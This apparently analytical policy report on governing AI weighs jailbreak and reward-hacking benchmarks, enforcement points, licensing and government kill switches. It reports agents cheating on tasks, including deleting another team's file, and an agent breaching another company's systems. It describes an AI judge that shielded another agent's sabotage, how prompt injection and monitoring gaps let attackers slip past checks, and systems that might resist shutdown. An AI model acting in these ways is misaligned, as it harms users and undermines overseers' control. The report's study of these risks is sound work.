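Jailbreaks still occur, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to them. The more useful measures are how much effort a jailbreak takes and what an attacker gains from it.

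Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had only got into the safety margin and had not reached the abilities that make the model dangerous.

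By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. It also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which would unlock a whole class of harmful requests.

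This account comes from a company that wanted its model back on the market, and it includes the government testers' opinion but not their data. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. The comparison with weaker models is better evidence, since anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. The speed of the repair also supports the case for guardrails, because steerability depends partly on being able to correct a system within weeks.

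FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a more independent comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Two months earlier, FAR.AI had tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* (2026), and low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain.

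Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the effort required to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

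The improvement is uneven even within a single model. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed the gains to developers' effort and investment, not to the models becoming more capable. Safeguards will therefore not improve automatically as models do, and developers who spend little on them will probably stay behind.

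More recently, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Six hours of expert work would deter most casual users but hardly a foreign intelligence service. That figure also covers only the first success. If the discoverer shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it, so how quickly the developer responds matters as much as how long the jailbreak took to find.

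### Cheating and misuse

These tests all involve a person who wants the model to do something harmful. An agent can also misbehave when its user has no harmful intent. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the two problems separately.

Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark counts how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Among 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

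The misuse benchmarks instead measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The table compares two models that appear in all three.

| Benchmark | What counts as a failure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent cheats during a run | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Chemical misuse safeguards | An attempt obtains help with chemical weapons | 1.4% | 5.7% |
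| Biological misuse safeguards | An attempt obtains help with biological weapons | 2.9% | 6.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra does better on all three, but a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. At the hospital, an attacker might hide instructions in the text of a fraudulent invoice. A buyer who looked only at cheating rates would miss this strength.

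The cheating rates are also rough estimates. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest, although it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the full data.

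Models also cheat outside these scenarios. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Refusal training and account checks do little to prevent it, because both the request and the user are innocent. Checks on the model's actions are the relevant guardrail, and a hospital that chose a model with a high cheating rate would need much better checks.

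### Whether an imperfect guardrail is worth having

One objection is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt at chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 5.7%, 12 attempts would give the same odds. Faisal notes Gray Swan's finding that misuse safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

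Defenders of guardrails argue that several layers together make misuse harder. Someone who asks a model fifty times for help making a chemical weapon leaves a conspicuous trail, and a provider that monitors accounts can close theirs long before the fiftieth request. The attacker then needs a new account, which is harder to get if the provider checks identity. Even a successful attempt may yield only a fragment of what the attacker needs.

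How much protection each added layer provides depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks would miss only 0.25% combined if their failures were independent, but the pair would still miss 5% if the same attacks defeated both. SecureBio's tests are evidence of some independence, since OpenAI's outer safeguards held while the model's own refusals were failing.

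Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026 also supports the reply. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever got past a safeguard. Some of the others may have given up quickly, and the competition shows nothing about a well-funded group. But it suggests that guardrails stop many people who are willing to try, which is valuable when there are many possible attackers.

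The reply is weaker if an attacker can use another model. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this by measuring what an attacker gains over the tools already available. In its hypothetical example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to decide which repairs are urgent, but it also implies that a strong guardrail loses much of its value once a poorly guarded model has the same abilities, and $300 is a low barrier for an attacker.

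FAR.AI therefore launched its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard containing only defences that some developers already use in production. A legal version would be a natural counterpart to a kill-switch mandate. It would raise minimum protections where developers differ most, and they could hardly call it technically impossible. Lawmakers would have to decide who tests compliance, how much access the testers get and how many mistaken blocks are acceptable. Developers now mostly settle these questions themselves, as Anthropic did when it blocked nearly all of biology and reopened much of it two months later.

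## The case for structural governance

Guardrails and kill switches both deal with an AI system's existing access to the world. Supporters of structural governance focus on how the system got that access. They argue that what the system is allowed to access, who relies on it, and who has authority over it largely determine, before any emergency, whether people can steer it.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks OpenAI put the responsibility in the wrong place when it attributed the Hugging Face breach to an agent that went rogue. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, weakened its refusals and relied on containment that failed. The agent then took about 17,600 actions over several days, still working on the task OpenAI had set. A better-behaved model might have held back,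 but DeBardeleben asks how an agent trying to do well on a test came to have real power over another company's systems.

### What an agent may touch

A hospital trusts a payments clerk partly because the clerk has a job and a reputation to lose, but an AI agent has neither. Engineers can retrain the agent or switch it off after a mistake, and a court can make the hospital pay, but none of this deters the agent when it selects an action. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. Developers could in principle build systems with a stake in their own future, but such systems might resist shutdown or hide defects to protect themselves. Discipline therefore has to come from how people deploy the agent.

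The simplest measure is to give the agent less access. Suppose the hospital's bank lets the agent pay only the 300 suppliers already on the hospital's books, and no more than $250,000 a day in total. Even if something goes wrong that nobody foresaw, the agent can misspend at most $250,000 in a day, and the money will go to companies the hospital knows and can ask for a refund. These limits would not have stopped two extra payments of $9,000, but they would contain a much worse failure.

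Koch concluded that filters alone rarely make an agent safe when its access is too broad. A filter often has to judge whether an action is dangerous, which is hard. On WebGuard, a benchmark that Koch cites, frontier models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk web actions without specialised safeguards. Newer models may well do better, but software can check whether a supplier is on a list without having to judge danger at all. An agent that can reach the whole hospital network may also have several ways to move money, and each would need its own filter. Koch argues from design principles and reports no new experiment, but the argument matches long experience in computer security.

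DeBardeleben goes further and suggests that a modest model whose changes are queued for review may be safer than a stronger model with direct control and sparse records. If so, a buyer who compares only the models' safety scores would miss much of what makes a deployment safe.

Decisions about access are a kind of policy, even when nobody treats them that way. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's 1999 argument that a technology's architecture regulates behaviour through design choices that legislators may not notice. The hospital's $10,000 limit, which a contractor might have set, is an example.

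### A separate enforcement point

Permissions need something to enforce them, and the model is poorly suited to doing so. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, a July 2026 opinion piece in The Next Web, takes its alternative from a 1972 US Air Force study that defined a reference monitor, the component of a computer system that decides whether to allow an action. The study required a trusted monitor to be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to verify completely. A frontier model meets none of these conditions. Text it reads can change its behavior, it does not reliably control access, and nobody can check its billions of parameters by hand.

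With a separate enforcement point, the hospital's model would read the invoice and propose to pay $9,000 to the glove supplier, but it could not make the payment itself, because neither the model nor the code it controls holds bank credentials. A policy engine, a small program outside the model, would check the proposal against the hospital's rules and the agent's permissions for this task. If the proposal passes, the enforcement point, which has access to the credentials, makes the payment. Otherwise, it refuses. The hospital could also have it send doubtful cases to a finance officer. In every case, the software records who made the request, through which model, on what data, under which policy and with what result.

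This gives staff a record in which to notice faults and a single place to change a rule or stop the agent, even if the model doesn't comply. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice may still get the model to propose a bad payment, but can't rewrite the policy that way. According to The Next Web, CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, contains a model this way and works even when the model remains vulnerable.

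An enforcement point can govern only the actions it covers. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that coverage is complete when the boundary around every effect a system can have on the world matches the boundary around every effect its rules cover. The two rarely match, because different teams usually draw them at different times. For example, an agent may have a filter on its outgoing email but none on its web browser, through which the same confidential data could leave. McCann calls the uncovered actions risk. The filter may also search emails for credit card numbers that the agent has no way to obtain. McCann calls such rules theatre, because they can make an organisation feel safer than it is.

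Adding more filters will not reliably close the gap, and McCann's reason is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, and it shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Compliance with a hospital's payment policy is such a property, so no software can inspect arbitrary agent code and always tell correctly whether it will break the policy.

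The theorem is weaker evidence against filters than it may seem, because it rules out only a filter that is perfect for all possible programs. It does not show how often a good filter errs on the programs a hospital runs. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many purposes, but wants a firmer foundation where a single failure would be severe.

McCann would let programs compute anything but give them no direct means of acting. A program can only issue a directive, a structured description of the effect it requests, and the enforcement point examines the directive without analysing the program. No general method can determine whether a program will ever break the policy, but software can always determine whether a directive carries permission to pay a particular supplier.

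A system meets McCann's criterion, called coterminous governance, if it satisfies two conditions:

- every effect that the system can express passes through the enforcement point
- the system can still express all the computations it is meant to perform.

The second condition matters because a system that can do nothing would satisfy the first. McCann gives machine-checked proofs that both conditions can hold together. Speed is not much of an obstacle either. On McCann's test system, the median action took 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them, a negligible difference.

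The larger drawback is that most existing agent frameworks would have to be rebuilt, because they mix computation with action and McCann says designers cannot add the separation afterwards. McCann works for Mashin, a vendor in this field, and so has a commercial reason to recommend a new architecture. That interest does not affect the proofs, but it might have influenced the judgement that partial coverage is inadequate.

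To support that judgement, McCann calculates how gaps in monitoring accumulate. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and the agent's actions are independent, then the chance of at least one uncovered action in n actions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63% after 100 actions and more than 99.99% after 1,000. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the hospital's agent makes the same kind of payment all day, and a monitor that covers those payments covers nearly everything the agent does. An uncovered action may also be harmless. The calculation therefore probably overstates the danger from a routine agent, but it probably understates the danger from an attacker, who will look for the actions the monitor doesn't cover.

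McCann also admits that a system with complete coverage enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. The enforcement point would have approved and recorded every one of the hospital's double payments, because each went to an approved supplier and fell below the $10,000 limit. Complete coverage guarantees that the hospital's rules apply to every payment, but someone still has to think of the rule against paying an invoice twice.

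For this reason DeBardeleben wants a separate process to review proposed actions. In one arrangement, a second system criticises each proposal, a policy gate sends sensitive ones for approval, and an auditor later examines the whole record. The reviewer needs a different task or different information, since a second copy of the same model may have the same blind spots. In a simulation by Anthropic, an AI judge declined to report a research agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the work.

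The auditor's job is perhaps the most important one. A hospital that is happy with its agent may raise the approval limit to $15,000, then to $25,000, then remove it for regular suppliers. Each change looks reasonable, and only somebody who reads the record over a year or two will see how much authority the hospital has handed over.

### Who relies on the system

People come to depend on a technology in much the same gradual way. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the result a dilemma of control. A society can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its social effects. By the time those effects are visible, the technology is so embedded in social and economic life that change is "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

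The hospital goes through both stages. By the time it has a good reason to return to manual payments, its clerks have gone.

A regulator might know exactly what is wrong with an AI system but lack the means to fix it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists the means a society needs to intervene: technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support.

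The dilemma applies only partly to AI. A provider can alter a model overnight or restore last month's version, which is impossible with a motorway. But the organisation using the model becomes harder to change as staff leave, skills fade and other software comes to depend on the model's output. Rules about dependence therefore focus on the organisation.

Collingridge favoured governance that can adapt to new evidence, and did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For the hospital, this means keeping its decisions easy to reverse. It could rehearse manual payments, store its records in a format that another provider's system can read, and avoid long contracts. These measures cost money every year and may never prove useful, so a hospital under financial pressure will be tempted to drop them.

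Developers can also plan in advance how to restrict or withdraw a model after release, as *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other businesses depended on either. *Deployment Corrections* raises the concern that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as they spread into more products and more sensitive uses.

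Much of the preparation they recommend is contractual. A developer would reserve the right to restrict its model and would exempt emergencies from its promises about availability, so that it is not under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model early. Customers with safety-critical uses would have to maintain a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer would also keep a list of these customers so that it could warn them before other customers and cut off their access last.

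A list of protected customers leaves those customers exposed to errors if the model itself is at fault. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer automatically suspends access for everyone except essential users, who keep getting wrong answers to about 15% of their requests until staff shut the model down completely. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that customers may sign a contract requiring a fallback and then fail to build an adequate one. For a few decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they suggest that limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

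The danger discussed so far is that switching off a faulty system would be too disruptive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system malfunctions or rebels. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators has a reason to educate them and keep their consent.

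If AI does most of this work more cheaply, that reason weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the replacement. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens, as in some oil states today. The obvious remedies can make matters worse. Government support for people who have lost their incomes protects them from poverty, but it also gives the government power over them when they have less to bargain with.

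This scenario is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a kill switch. Every AI system in it might do exactly what its owner asks, so there would be no incident to trigger a shutdown and no particular system to shut down. Nothing in it would clearly count as a covered incident under H.R. 9917.

The argument is theoretical, and its later steps are much less certain than its first ones. Retired people in democracies keep their votes and pensions although they no longer work, so political power does not follow directly from economic usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause or a severe crisis might give institutions time to adjust.

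Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI systems' ownership of assets and tax the revenue that AI generates. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. The case for limiting dependence on AI in a hospital or a power grid is stronger, because it depends only on the modest claim that organisations lose skills they don't use.

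### Who has authority over the system

At present, the company that sells an AI system often writes and enforces the rules described above. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that a company can't meaningfully govern itself. Other industries have outside oversight. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened the independence of financial auditors, and the Food and Drug Administration examines clinical trial data itself before it approves a drug. Under the Basel III rules, outside supervisors judge whether banks hold enough capital. AI developers still set many of their own safety thresholds, run their own evaluations and decide whether the results are good enough.

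Sawaf argues that even a flawless internal check would be inadequate because nobody outside the company could confirm that it was flawless. This is right about verification but too dismissive of voluntary cooperation. SecureBio found a missing layer of refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI gave it access, and OpenAI then fixed the fault. But OpenAI could have refused access, and a company with more to hide has more reason to refuse.

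Sawaf would solve this by placing a judgement layer between an AI system and its users. The layer would see every request and response, apply rules written by public authorities, and answer to somebody other than the system's operator, who would not own it. This would give outsiders the continuous access that regulators now lack, but it would also expose the hospital's records to another organisation, and if the layer failed, every system behind it might stop.

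A less intrusive option is to require permission before deployment. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence that covers one system in a specific place for a specific purpose. An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. To be approved, the deployment must reach a threshold on every dimension, set for that country and field, so excellent accuracy can't compensate for a poor shutdown mechanism. In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. If the threshold for human control were 70, a deployment with a score of 74 and an interval of 66 to 82 would fail.

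The licence would expire after a set period. The authority could also suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, or if the system changed beyond what the licence covered. This last condition might have helped the hospital, whose trouble began when the provider updated the model. A new assessment could have tested the updated agent on last month's invoices and found the double payments before any money moved.

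Saparning's scheme is untested and makes some difficult judgements look easier than they are. It isn't clear how an assessor would combine discrimination, job losses and geopolitical effects into one number for the impact on third parties. Frequent updates are a more practical problem. If each required weeks of review, hospitals would run outdated models, but if reviewers approved most updates automatically, the licence would mean little. An authority would need a quick standard test for minor changes and a full assessment for major ones.

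Revoking a licence interrupts work, as a kill switch does, so a regulator may hesitate to revoke one that a hospital depends on. It would make sense for the regulator to require a working fallback before granting the licence.

Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover unlicensed systems. This relies on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. The provider would have a reason to test its updates more carefully if it had to refund the duplicate payments, and the hospital would have a reason to check its ledger every day if it bore the loss. A sensible rule might divide the loss between them, since each could prevent part of it cheaply.

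But liability affects an agent only through the people who deploy it. DeBardeleben warns that liability will take effect mainly after the harm unless organisations turn it into preventive controls. It also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay, and insurers will struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Liability is therefore better suited to harms like double payments than to the disasters that worry supporters of a kill switch.

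Authority matters inside organisations as well. O'Brien and colleagues cite the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker can pull to halt work. In one of their scenarios, a model starts misbehaving at night while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team consults a written plan and shuts the model down without waking them, which is possible only because someone gave the team leader that authority in advance.

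In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour policies that would help in many possible futures, because nobody can reliably predict which harms AI will cause. They mainly recommend resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They also expect AI to transform society gradually, but the argument for resilience does not depend on this, since being able to recover matters more if surprises come quickly.

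Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because such policies create single points of failure. If ten hospitals use the same provider, one bad update can disrupt payments at all ten. Dividing them among three providers would limit the damage from any one fault, though each provider would need auditing and a fault somewhere would be more likely.

Licensing is in some tension with resilience, although supporters of structural governance sometimes write as if all their measures were compatible. Large companies can afford a demanding assessment more easily than small ones, so a strict licence may leave hospitals with fewer providers to choose from. A regulator could reduce the conflict by reserving full assessments for dangerous uses.

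### Speed, vagueness and emergencies

Critics can fairly complain that institutions are slow. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the law's difficulty in keeping up with technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. Sawaf accepts that courts judge events afterwards and that auditors may visit once a quarter or once a year, which is little use against a system that acts all day.

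The complaint that structural measures are slow applies to some much more than others. Once staff have put a rule into an enforcement point, software applies it in a fraction of a millisecond. The hospital can narrow its agent's credentials within hours, and a large buyer can demand a fallback in its next contract. A national licensing system or a limit on market concentration could take years. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that waiting for certainty makes these slower measures even harder to adopt, which is a good reason to pass simple rules early and revise them often.

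Vagueness is a harder problem. Koch warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance standard while its agent has no meaningful controls. Koch proposes rewriting every control to name the actor, the action, the thing it affects, the conditions, the decision, the record to keep and the person responsible. "People must stay in control of payments" might become a rule that the agent cannot send more than $10,000 without a finance officer's approval, that the software records the approval, and that the finance director answers for failures. A proposal that nobody can rewrite this way isn't yet a control, though it may be a worthy goal. Several of the remedies for gradual disempowerment are not yet controls in this sense. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open question.

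In an emergency, structural governance can offer whatever people have already put in place, which may be a lot. DeBardeleben's list of controls includes an external way to stop the agent and the ability to reverse its actions. A hospital with these controls, a fallback, and a finance officer authorized to act could suspend its payments agent in minutes. On this view, a local kill switch is one part of good deployment.

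None of that would help the hospital if somebody else's agent escaped and attacked its network. A provider's contracts and customer lists also wouldn't control a model that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Narrower permissions might have prevented the escape, but once an agent has escaped, somebody still needs the power to stop it wherever it is running.

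## The case against a government power to shut AI down

Someone may need the power to stop an escaped agent, but it need not be a government official. Critics of a state shutdown power fear that officials would use it for political ends or by mistake, and doubt that it would work against the systems that most need stopping. If they are right on both counts, the power would mainly affect law-abiding companies and the people who rely on them.

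The objection is to letting an official order a shutdown that neither the AI's provider nor the organization using it wants. A hospital could still revoke its own agent's credentials, and a provider could still suspend a faulty model.

### Who may order a stop, what it covers and when

Klaassen and Frazier, writing in the national security publication Lawfare, found it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly detailed, but it settles only some of these questions.

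It gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, which will not reassure critics. The secretary is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss, and can decide without any other official's agreement.

The scope of an order is less clear, since the bill does not define "shut down". If the hospital's payments agent caused an incident serious enough to qualify, the Secretary might stop the faulty version of the model, every version of it, or everything the provider sells. The order must be proportionate, but the Secretary decides first whether it is, and a court might not rule for weeks.

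The trigger is broad because a covered incident includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that cheats on a task arguably does this, and Gray Swan caught even the best model cheating in 0.8% of test runs. At that rate, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would cheat on about eight of them. Ordinary work probably gives agents fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, but every large provider would still be likely to have reported qualifying incidents, and those reports would give the Secretary legal grounds for an order.

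An official who wanted to punish a company could exploit this. For example, if a provider's chief executive criticised the president shortly before an election, the Secretary could order a shutdown over an old incident that engineers had fixed within a minute. The appeals court would probably strike the order down as disproportionate. But a request for the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, and customers may leave before the court rules. The Secretary may not need to issue an order at all, because a private hint could change the company's behaviour, and there would be no order for a court to review.

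Honest officials can also act too soon. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June followed a reported jailbreak. Anthropic later found that weaker models could match the jailbreak's results. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a complaint in the British Parliament that the US government had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. Outsiders could hardly have checked the jailbreak report in that time.

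Supporters of H.R. 9917 see this episode as a reason to pass a statute. But a new shutdown power would not by itself remove the existing power under the export law, so an official who could not meet the new statute's conditions might use the export law again.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) make almost the opposite complaint from Klaassen and Frazier. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, they say they think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. They studied one method, cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. If companies refused to act, the realistic route would be the courts. Both complaints may be right, because an official could have ample authority over a provider that officials can reach but very little power over an agent on machines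 that nobody has located.

### Britain's rejection of a kill switch

By early June 2026, seven weeks before H.R. 9917, Sobel (2026) had proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which set out "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems they run. Eleven other British MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, supported it. The amendment would have let a minister order a shutdown on reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could be large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

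Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, later proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The UK government rejected a kill switch for AI on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing the models elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect Britons from superintelligent systems built in the United States. The government also opposed Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence, which more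 than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The Cabinet Office's reason is sound for some dangers. If an agent on American servers is attacking British banks, stopping British customers from using the same model achieves nothing. The reason is much weaker when a system does harm where people use it. If a faulty model were recommending the wrong drug doses in British hospitals, shutting it off in Britain would protect British patients even if it kept running elsewhere. The reason is also weaker in the country that hosts the system, and Kokotajlo's remark implies that an American switch could matter a great deal.

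The British government seems to accept part of this, because it wants a related power. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains a government proposal for "vendor-related directions". A minister who thought a supplier's product could endanger national security could order an essential service to disable it, remove it or stop using it. The proposal does not mention AI, but a minister could presumably use it to make hospitals drop a particular model. The order would go to the hospitals, so it would not need an American provider's cooperation. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were considering a power to limit access to any AI that seriously threatens national security.

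By the end of November, Burnham was seeking an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles for it, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Such an agreement could answer the Cabinet Office's objection if the countries that host the systems signed it. But the announcement does not explain how anyone would step in, and it proposes no shutdown power within Britain.

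### Europe's fear of an American switch

Customers abroad have another reason to worry about a shutdown power, since they cannot vote out the officials who hold it. Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) took its title from Europe's reaction when Anthropic halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, argues that Europeans overreacted. In this view, US officials panicked over the jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other tool. A White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to turn customers away. That is a good argument against expecting deliberate coercion, but it is less reassuring about panic, because a European hospital would lose its payments agent whether officials coerced or panicked.

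European officials have failed to secure guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, made this his main request when he travelled to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. The EU did not get even an informal promise. Leaders at the G7 summit discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but US controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

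The fear also hurts the United States. Reiners expects some European buyers to find Chinese open-weight models hard to resist, because they are cheap and reduce dependence on American suppliers. US officials accepted similar reasoning in 2025, when they relaxed controls on Nvidia's chip exports to China to avoid losing the market to Huawei. If officials use a kill switch too readily, customers may move to systems that no provider can switch off, which would make AI deployment harder to steer.

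Britain has responded mostly with money. A minister told Parliament in June that the government was investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI, according to Westminster Brief. But MPs voted 255 to 77 that month against requiring a strategy on foreign technology, which would have covered support for domestic alternatives, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A member of the House of Lords has since proposed a similar requirement. Such a strategy would complement a domestic kill switch, which can stop a foreign system inside Britain but cannot keep one running.

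### Internet shutdowns as a precedent

Governments have been shutting off the internet for years, so there is some evidence about how they use this kind of power. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect. The largest went offline within minutes of each other, and almost the whole country lost access for about five days. The government needed only a few companies to obey because they carried nearly all the traffic.

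The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments imposed them during protests and elections, and sometimes to prevent cheating in school exams. Democracies shut down the internet too, and India accounted for 84 of the 296.

India has also tried to limit its government's power to shut down the internet by law. In January 2020 its Supreme Court ruled on a shutdown in Kashmir that had begun the previous August. It held that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders so that people could challenge them. Later that year, the government capped each order at 15 days. The cap did little because the same officials could issue a new order when the old one ran out, and Kashmir did not get high-speed mobile internet back until February 2021.

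Internet shutdowns are an imperfect comparison for AI shutdowns. A government that shuts down the internet usually wants to stop people from communicating, whereas one that stops an AI system may be responding to a hazard in the system itself. People can also organise a protest without AI. An AI shutdown is therefore easier to justify and less useful for suppressing dissent, though it will become more useful if people come to rely on chatbots for their news. The people harmed may also be different, since Egypt cut off its own population, but an American order could cut off Europeans and leave Americans unaffected.

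Even so, the precedent partly supports the critics, because governments that acquired this power for emergencies have used it for purposes as minor as school exams.

### One provider or five

Egypt's government could easily shut down the internet in 2011 because the country had few providers. An AI kill switch would also work best with few choke points, but protection against abuse and outages calls for many providers.

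In this hypothetical example, two countries use AI in all their hospitals. One provider serves every hospital in the first country, while five providers each serve a fifth of the hospitals in the second. Each provider has a 95% chance of correctly carrying out a stop order within an hour, and a 2% chance per year of a serious interruption caused by a technical fault or a wrongful order. If the providers are independent, the two countries compare as follows.

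| | One provider | Five providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an order to stop everything succeeds within an hour | 95% | 77% |
| Chance of at least one interruption in a year | 2% | 9.6% |
| Share of hospitals that one interruption affects | 100% | 20% |
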